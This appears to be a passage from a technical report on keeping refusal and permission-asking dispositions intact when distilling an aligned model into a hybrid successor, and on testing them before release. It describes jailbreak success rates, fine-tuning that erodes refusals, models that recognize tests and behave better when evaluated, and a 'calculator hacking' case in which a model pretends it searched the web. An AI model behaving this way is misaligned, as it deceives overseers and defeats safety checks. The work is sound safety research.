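In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this reduced the success rate of attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer from 23.0% to 0.5%. For attacks that automatically search for text to add to a request, the rate fell from 51.0% to 0.4%. An earlier method based on additional safety data had already cut these rates to 0.8% and 1.6%, so the choice of penalty may matter less than training on such contexts at all. A developer converting an old model usually has both the aligned model and its base, and could build the same kind of teacher for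 a hybrid.

ARD suggests how to choose the examples. The developer would search for attacks that work on the current student, then train it to give the answer that the teacher gives to the plain request:

L = Σₜ D(P(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | x′, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the plain request, x′ is the version altered by the attack, and y is the teacher's answer to x. The teacher never receives x′, so y can be a good target even if the attack would have worked on the teacher too. The training set would also need harmless requests with unusual wording, or the student might learn to refuse anything that looks strange.

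This direct training is most needed against attacks on recurrent memory. A transformer teacher has no recurrent state, so its alignment training would not have taught it a defense that distillation could transfer.

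## Whether the dispositions survive further capability training

Developers build a successor to do more than its predecessor could, so distillation is rarely the last stage of training. They then train the new model on new documents, harder problems and longer tasks, many of which the old model could not handle. Most of that data gives the model no practice in refusing, admitting uncertainty or asking permission.

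Training after the conversion can be far larger than the conversion itself. In *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026), developers used 1.3 billion tokens to convert a transformer into a 9-billion-parameter hybrid, then trained the hybrid on almost 2 trillion more, about 1,500 times as many. They started from a checkpoint partway through pretraining, so the model had no post-trained dispositions to lose. A developer who distilled an aligned model and then followed the same plan would expose its dispositions to all of that training. The evidence on how well dispositions survive further training comes from transformers, and mostly from much shorter training.

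### How later training weakens a disposition

The simplest cause is overwriting. Suppose a student matches its teacher perfectly on some set of prompts, so that the KL divergence there is zero. If later training changes the student's weights by a small amount Δ, the divergence becomes approximately

D ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is a table of how sensitive the student's probabilities on those prompts are to its weights. The result can't be negative, so training on other text either preserves the match or makes it worse. Doubling the change in the weights makes the divergence four times as large. If the new data contains no dangerous requests, nothing in the loss counts against a change in how the student answers them.

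Researchers disagree about what the new training overwrites. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe an account in which safety depends on a small set of directions in the weights, but they note that other researchers contest it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the refusal mechanism near the output. If so, the model may still recognize harm, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and easy to restore.

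A model can also learn a skill that its refusals don't cover. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* reports that Llama3-8B at first solved no tasks and gave no harmful answers when text was rewritten in a new form, probably because it couldn't use that form. After training on harmless examples, it solved 64.3% of school mathematics problems in the new form, but it also gave harmful answers to 40.3% of harmful requests. Training on refusals in ordinary text barely lowered that rate, while training on the same refusals in the new form lowered it to 8.3%.

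Other dispositions weakened too. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini sided with the user's stated opinion 56.0% of the time in ordinary text and 70.3% in the rewritten form. Its rate of stereotyped answers to questions with too little information rose from 7.3% to 28.7%. A tenth of its training examples were harmful, which may have made this worse.

Rewards can also weaken dispositions. If an office assistant earns more reward for finishing quickly, reinforcement learning will favor attempts in which it didn't stop to ask permission. But rewards for capability don't always do damage. Olmo 3's safety score rose during reinforcement learning that had no safety category.

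### Evidence from harmless fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-4 rated 31.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests as highly harmful. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected.

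Newer models have the same problem. Seth and colleagues warn that training on harmless medical, legal or coding data can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did. But the results vary between developers. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, but UltraMedical was consistently safer.

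The best evidence against a general decline comes from Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four models on five harmless datasets with four settings each, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe questions after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes, then less common. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, a 4-billion-parameter model was safer, and only the smallest model was less safe on average.

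They also found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a dangerous request with a single letter, and that the automated judge called many of these answers unsafe. Some reported losses of safety may therefore be losses of coherence. The study used LoRA and small datasets, so it can't show what happens when a developer trains all of a successor's weights on hundreds of billions of tokens.

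### Evidence from reasoning training

Training a model to reason at length can leave it able to detect harmful requests but not refuse them. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusals from a model's internal activity, then applied it at each token while reasoning models processed harmful requests. In many poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed about as high as in well-aligned ones for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety scores, such as Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no drop.

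A small number of attention heads caused much of the fall. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the success rate of harmful requests below 10%. Yin and colleagues also ranked safety examples by the size of the drop and trained on only those with the largest drops, which made up 1.7% of the usual data. This improved safety about as much as training on all of it. A hybrid has far fewer attention heads, and nobody has checked whether its recurrent layers can suppress refusals in the same way.

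### Mixing in old data

The usual way to preserve an old skill is to keep training on examples of it during the new training. Thinking Machines tested this by training Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained transformer, on the company's internal documents. To preserve the model's chat behavior, the company mixed in public chat prompts with answers that Qwen3-8B had generated before the new training. These answers preserved the behavior better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B.

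| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval (following exact instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

Chat data prevented most of the damage but also reduced the documents' share of the training data. No proportion of chat data fully preserved the original score. LoRA didn't either, and the model learned less from the documents when trained with it.

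Safety examples have a similar limit. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data, the rate of highly harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, but the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning. The experiment with rewritten text suggests that the kind of example can matter more than the number. A developer who teaches a successor to use a new tool should therefore include refusals that involve the tool.

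### Penalizing drift

A developer can also save a copy of the distilled student and penalize later versions for moving away from it:

L = L_task + λ · D(P₀ ‖ Q)

Here P₀ is the saved copy, Q is the model in training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The copy has the successor's architecture and tokenizer, so the developer doesn't need to run the old model. *RefusalGuard* uses a narrower constraint that limits changes to the internal structure behind refusals. During mathematics training, this preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA did, and mathematics scores were competitive.

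In reinforcement learning, a penalty on drift gives the same kind of optimum as DPO. The optimal probability of each answer is the saved copy's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the saved copy of the office assistant asks permission 90% of the time. The reward is 1 for acting without asking and 0.7 for asking, because asking takes time. The optimal model then asks 87% of the time when β is 1, but only 31% of the time when β is 0.1.

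If asking had no effect on the reward, the exponential would be the same for both choices and the rate would stay at 90% for any β. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) proves more generally that safety doesn't degrade if reward and safety are statistically independent. Dispositions such as asking permission or admitting uncertainty will often fail to meet this condition, because they can take time or lower a score. The developer would then have to reward the disposition directly or use a stronger penalty, which also slows the learning of new skills. The penalty applies only to the training prompts, so behavior on other prompts can still drift.

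Another option is to repair the weights after capability training. Seth and colleagues use the term post-hoc weight patching for methods that calculate the difference between an aligned model's weights and its base model's, then use it to correct the drifted model. The difference calculated from the old transformer can't be applied to a hybrid's new layers, so the developer would need to save the hybrid's weights before and after the stage that taught it the dispositions, and subtract the earlier weights from the later ones.

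### Distilling again

An alternative is to let the model drift and then repair it, as in the last row of the table above. Thinking Machines used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for on-policy distillation, on chat prompts unrelated to the documents. The model's instruction following almost returned to its original level, and its knowledge of the documents also rose. This is the most direct evidence that re-distillation can repair drift, but Thinking Machines tested only one transformer and didn't measure refusal or honesty.

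Some developers already distill repeatedly during post-training. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* describes a recipe in which the developer runs on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers, refreshes the teachers, and then runs a second round. The teachers specialize in areas such as mathematics, code and agent tasks, so the purpose is to combine capabilities.

An old teacher model can't repair behavior in situations it can't interpret. The original Llama3-8B couldn't use the rewritten text, for example, so its scores on answers in that form would have been nearly worthless. One solution is to give the teacher the request in ordinary text and the student the same request in the new form, but this works only if someone can translate between the two.

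### The safety tax

Repairs can reduce a model's ability, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that part of this loss comes from training on fixed answers. Whether a model refuses depends mostly on the first few tokens, but SFT trains on every token of the answer and so disturbs sound reasoning.

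The OPSA method makes a frozen copy of the model and adds an instruction to the copy's prompt. The instruction encourages refusal for harmful requests and help for harmless ones. The original model then writes its own answers without the instruction, and training moves its probabilities toward those of the instructed copy, changing almost nothing where the two already agree.

They compared OPSA with two kinds of SFT, using five reasoning transformers of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. SafeChain uses answers from a larger model, and ThinkSafe uses answers that the model wrote itself under an instruction to refuse. The averages across the five models are:

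| Training | Safety score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 89.7 | 67.9 |

OPSA nearly eliminated the average loss of reasoning, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. In Qwen3-1.7B, the rate rose from 0.2% to 11.9%. Against an attack that keeps revising its prompt, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe in three of the five models. Reinforcement learning may also avoid the loss of reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning gave unstable safety gains and weakened reasoning.

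### A schedule with numbers

Thinking Machines suggests alternating between new training and distillation. Its own results give a rough idea of how this might work over several rounds. IFEval fell by 6 points in training and then regained 4, or two thirds of the gap. If every round had the same effect, the scores would be:

| Round | After new training | After distilling again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
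| 2 | 77.0 | 82.3 |
| 3 | 76.3 | 82.1 |
| 4 | 76.1 | 82.0 |

The losses don't add up indefinitely, because a larger gap gives each repair more to recover. If training costs d points per round and distillation recovers a share c of the gap, the gap after each repair settles at

d(1 − c) / c

which here is 6 × (1/3) / (2/3), or 3 points.

Suppose the developer plans 300 billion tokens of new training, in six rounds of 50 billion. If each repair takes 2 billion tokens, as much as the on-policy stage in Raje and colleagues' conversions, the repairs add 12 billion tokens, or 4%. With twelve rounds of 25 billion, the loss per round might halve to 3 points. The score would settle at 83.5 after each repair and 80.5 before it, but the repairs would take 24 billion tokens, or 8%. The repairs add a larger percentage to the compute than to the token count, because the student has to generate the text.

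These figures depend on the teacher staying equally useful, which becomes less likely as the student learns to do things the teacher can't. The developer should measure each disposition separately, because the repair may restore instruction following faster than refusal.

### Whether distilled dispositions wear off faster

None of these studies applies the same further training to both a model that learned its dispositions by distillation and one that learned them from the original alignment recipe. There are reasons to expect that either model would retain its dispositions better.

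A distilled disposition could be more fragile if the student learned it from a narrow set of prompts. Two models can also refuse equally often after SFT and then diverge in the next stage, as happened in experiments that added safety text to pretraining. But distillation into fresh weights can fail to transfer abilities that the teacher had only suppressed, which leaves less for later training to bring back. A converted student would not have that advantage because it starts from the teacher's weights.

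The choice of training data may matter more than the method. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* describes versions of Llama 2 trained on the same chat data but different selections of safety examples. After further fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded up to 10.33 percentage points more often when the safety examples resembled the new data than when they didn't. This is a problem for developers, because a model may need examples from a new setting to refuse requests there, as it did with the rewritten text. However, the refusals in rewritten form helped as part of the new training, whereas the similar examples came before it.

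Olmo Hybrid would be a good subject for a direct comparison because one version of it has already gone through most of Olmo 3's recipe. Researchers could distill Olmo 3 into the same hybrid base until the new version refused as often as the existing one, then train both on the same mathematics data and measure how often each refuses during that training.

### When the teacher is weaker than the student

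On-policy distillation can make a strong student worse if the prompts are too hard for the teacher. Suppose the student assigns a probability of 90% to the correct next step in a proof and the teacher assigns it 30%. The student's reward for that step is log(0.3/0.9), or −1.10, so training discourages the correct step.

The old model doesn't need to be better at everything to be useful, however. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the teacher answered only 18% of the questions about the documents, while the student answered 36%. The student still regained its ability to follow instructions, and its score on those questions rose to 41%. The prompts covered ordinary chat, which the teacher was better at. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* also presents evidence that a student trained on-policy can outperform a teacher that SFT has damaged.

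*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for on-policy distillation to succeed. The student and teacher must have compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must offer something the student hasn't already learned. In the paper's tests, teachers of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from the same family were indistinguishable to the student, so size alone added nothing. An old model used as the teacher could meet the second condition once its successor has lost a disposition. It may fail the first if the successor has learned to reason for thousands of tokens and the old model answers immediately.

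Dispositions are hardest to preserve when they depend on the new ability. A successor might write a dangerous program that the old model fails to penalize because it can't detect the danger. OPSA avoids this mismatch because its teacher is a copy of the student and has the same abilities. But that teacher follows a written instruction instead of the old model's behavior, and it can only bring out a disposition that the successor still has.

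Fu and colleagues check for this before training by counting how often the instruction turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. Across three models, instructions with a higher rate always led to less harmful students. A developer could run the same count on tasks the old model can't do. If no instruction changes the successor's answers on those tasks, the successor will need new examples from people or from another model that can handle them.

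## Testing whether the dispositions arrived

Approval tests should come after the last stage of training, because capability training can weaken a disposition that distillation transferred. Whoever approves the release should set the prompts, graders and pass marks before seeing any results. The tests should require the student to write full answers, because a converted student can rank good answers highly and still fail to produce them.

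### Models to compare the student with

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an office assistant still asks permission before irreversible actions. Five models attempt the same tasks, with these invented results:

| Model | Asks permission |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 92% |
| Student before distillation | 40% |
| Student of a similar teacher that rarely asks | 65% |
| Student trained by the original alignment recipe | 84% |
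| Distilled student | 88% |

The teacher's score is the target for the student. The student didn't ask on 12% of tasks and the teacher didn't ask on 8%, so a developer who tested only the student might wrongly blame distillation for the full 12%.

Testing the student before distillation shows whether it already had the disposition. In a conversion, however, a network that has just received the teacher's weights may write nonsense, and a model that can't write coherently will neither ask permission nor act. A fairer baseline is a converted copy trained on general text just long enough to write coherently.

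The developer can distill a second student from a similar teacher that lacks the disposition, to rule out the explanation that imitating any competent assistant would have worked. In the example, the original student gained 48 points and the second student gained 25, so only the remaining 23 points depend on the original teacher's habit of asking. This control is expensive because the developer has to train a second teacher, as Tang and Yen did with their cautious and harm-accepting versions of Qwen3-32B.

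The student trained with the original recipe helps identify the cause of a low score. If it had also scored far below the teacher, the new architecture or its base model would be a more likely cause than distillation.

### The win-and-tie rate

Developers also need a way to summarize many tests. Hauzenberger and colleagues count a student as at least as good as its teacher on benchmark b if

A_S(b) ≥ (1 − α) A_T(b)

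where A_S and A_T are the student's and teacher's scores and α is the tolerance. The win-and-tie rate is the share of benchmarks on which this holds. They call distillation lossless if the rate is at least 50% with no tolerance, and they report the smallest tolerance at which it reaches 50%.

They tested instruction-tuned hybrids whose layers combine recurrence with attention to recent tokens. These are six of the 14 scores for the student of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

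| Benchmark | Teacher | Student | Student / teacher | Win or tie at α = 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.100 | Yes |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.000 | Yes |
| HumanEval+ (code, stricter tests) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.982 | Yes |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.976 | No |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.885 | No |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.625 | No |

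With no tolerance, the student matches or beats its teacher on six of the 14 benchmarks in the full set. Its reported tolerance is 0.02, which adds HumanEval+ and brings the count to seven, or half. The student of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needed 0.05. By the same calculation, a *Mamba in the Llama* hybrid that kept half its attention layers matched its teacher on none of the 14 and would need about 0.33.

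The rate doesn't measure how badly a student does on the other half of the benchmarks. The Llama student would have had the same rate if it had scored zero on IFEval. Before approving a student, a developer should calculate the rate separately for dispositions such as refusal and require a pass on every important one.

Testing dispositions also requires comparing failure rates. If a teacher refuses 99.5% of harmful requests and its student refuses 98%, the two count as tied at a tolerance of 0.02, but the student gives four times as many harmful answers.

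### Disagreements that an average hides

Two models with the same refusal rate can fail on different requests. Suppose a teacher and student each refuse 950 of 1,000 harmful requests. If they answer the same 50, they never disagree. If they answer a different 50 each, they disagree on 100 requests, or 10%, and every one of the student's failures is new. In general, if the models' failure rates are a and b, the share of requests on which they disagree lies between

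|a − b| and a + b

as long as a + b is no more than 1. The developer should therefore record both models' answers to each request and count the cases where only one of them failed.

Some disagreement between the teacher and student comes from random sampling. If a model refuses each request with 95% probability, two runs of it will disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of requests on average. Running the teacher twice gives a baseline for this disagreement, and sampling each request several times shows which differences persist.

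It also matters which model fails when the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 40 requests, and the student fails on 30 of them. If both models were equally likely to fail, the student would fail on 30 or more of the 40 in about one in 900 tests. Someone should then read the 30 requests, since they may share a language, a subject or a tool that the distillation prompts left out.

### What a clean test can rule out

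If a student fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a student passes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A student that fails at that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials, and one that fails an average of once in 3,000 trials has a 37% chance.

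If the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, a service that receives a million harmful requests a day could have up to 1,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 million trials without a failure.

Even these figures hold only if the tests are good. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 requests are not 3,000 independent trials. If the grader misses a fifth of the failures, the limit on the failure rate after 3,000 trials rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800. The limit also applies only to the kinds of requests tested, and attackers will choose others.

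### Estimating rarer failures

A model can look safe because the test samples each request only once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five transformers without any jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The models' safety ranking also changed with more samples, so comparing a student with its teacher on a single answer per request could give the wrong result.

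Importance sampling makes rare failures cheaper to measure. The developer makes an unsafe copy of the model, samples answers from the copy, and corrects for how much more likely the copy was to write them:

estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ) / U(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and P and U are the probabilities that the original model and the unsafe copy give to answer xᵢ. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, the copy does so half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the copy. Out of 500 samples from the copy, about 250 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000, so the estimate is 250 / 5,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

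Angell and colleagues made their unsafe copies by steering the models' internal activity. They matched estimates from brute-force sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Rewording a request could greatly change the risk. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3 in 10 million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance for one paraphrase. The method needs access to the weights, which a developer has. The tests covered only single questions and models that don't reason at length. Steering works on some recurrent models, so the method might work on a converted student, although the study didn't include one.

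In earlier work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output across many different prompts. They tested transformers with one, two or four layers on tokens that the models output between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. They used about 4 billion samples to find the true rates, then limited each method to 65,536 model runs. Searching for prompts that triggered the token, then correcting the estimate for that search, worked best. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating its tail also beat ordinary sampling. But the prompts were artificial, and each failure was a single token, which is much simpler than a harmful conversation.

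Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the search methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that they often fail dangerously on the rarest tokens, finding no trigger and returning an estimate of zero. A new method that moves toward the failure in stages was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they probably should be in a decision about release.

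*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast how likely the riskiest prompts in a large deployment are to produce a bad behavior. It estimates this probability, p, for each test prompt, then extrapolates from the ten highest values. Under its model, −log p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. For example, if p is 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest of 1,000, then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink to about 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000, which means probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60.

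When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which leaves out other wordings of it. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer, and could then reliably predict the worst risk among held-out paraphrases.

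*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) covers the rarest failures with a known true rate. Its method trains a copy of the model to make the failure more common, then corrects for the change as in importance sampling. The tests covered more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, both transformers. For the simplest kind of event, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Its estimates could still be off by a factor of about 16, so it can distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in a million, but it can't reliably show that a student fails twice as often as its teacher.

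### Long conversations and tools

A developer replacing an old model can also test the student on the old model's real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for several GPT-5 models. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehavior occurred. For misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

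The predicted rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, assuming each rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the predictions. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. An auditor without access to private logs can replay public conversations instead. This gave typical errors of 2.44 times the true rate, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

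Replays test only one reply at a time, and the older model wrote all the earlier ones, so they can't show what happens when a student's own mistakes build up. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts in early experiments, but a recurrent student is more likely to get worse over a long conversation. The two hybrids with low win-and-tie tolerances illustrate the risk. When Hauzenberger and colleagues hid one item in a text of 4,096 tokens, the Llama student found it 14.8% of the time and the Qwen student 14.0%, while their teachers almost never missed it. The students' distillation data had no long texts, so better training might help.

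A developer should run whole conversations with a simulated user, vary the distance between a rule and the request that tests it, and ask the student to restate any rule it breaks.

Testing tool use is also difficult, because an untested student acting on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions. The simulator could use the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network access. Another model was then used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, where 50% is chance.

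### Models that recognize tests

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its scores will overstate its safety. A student could copy this habit from its teacher, and the two would then behave the same way on every test they recognize.

Current models can easily recognize tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior as tests or real use. It identified 98.9 to 100% of the records from each kind of conventional test, and wrongly labeled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. It relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. In alignment tests, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. In replayed conversations, no measure of recognition exceeded 2.6 times its real-use rate.

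Replays are a good check on conventional tests. The developer can also rewrite a test as a realistic task with the same dangerous choice. If the student chooses safely in the test but unsafely in the task, the test result isn't good evidence that it has the disposition.

### Deciding whether to release

These are reasonable responses to the main results:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The student causes severe harm in a realistic test, and a human reviewer confirms it | Stop the release |
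| The student behaves clearly worse when a test looks like real use | Stop the release and discount the earlier scores |
| The upper limit on severe failures, multiplied by expected use, is more than the developer can accept | Stop or restrict the release until there is better evidence |
| The student fails on a recognizable group of requests that the teacher handles well | Distill again with new prompts of that kind |
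| The student does no better than the student of a teacher without the disposition | Change the prompts or use soft labels, then distill again |
| The student can't recall rules from early in a conversation | Train on longer texts or keep more attention layers |

A severe failure should stop the release even if the teacher has the same fault, because matching the old model doesn't make the harm acceptable. A small increase in unnecessary refusals may only require more training. After any repair, the developer should rerun the failed test with new prompts, since the student may have learned the old ones, and repeat the other tests in case the repair caused new problems.

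Some uncertainty will remain after every test. A million replays will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Rare-event methods can search for rarer failures, but only those that someone has defined. A limited release with close monitoring would provide more trials but would expose some users to the risk.

The teacher also can't serve as a reference on tasks it could never do, so people have to judge the student's answers directly. A student that could tell real use from even the best simulation might behave differently once released. Graders can look for signs of this in its written reasoning, but that works only as long as the reasoning reveals what the model intends.
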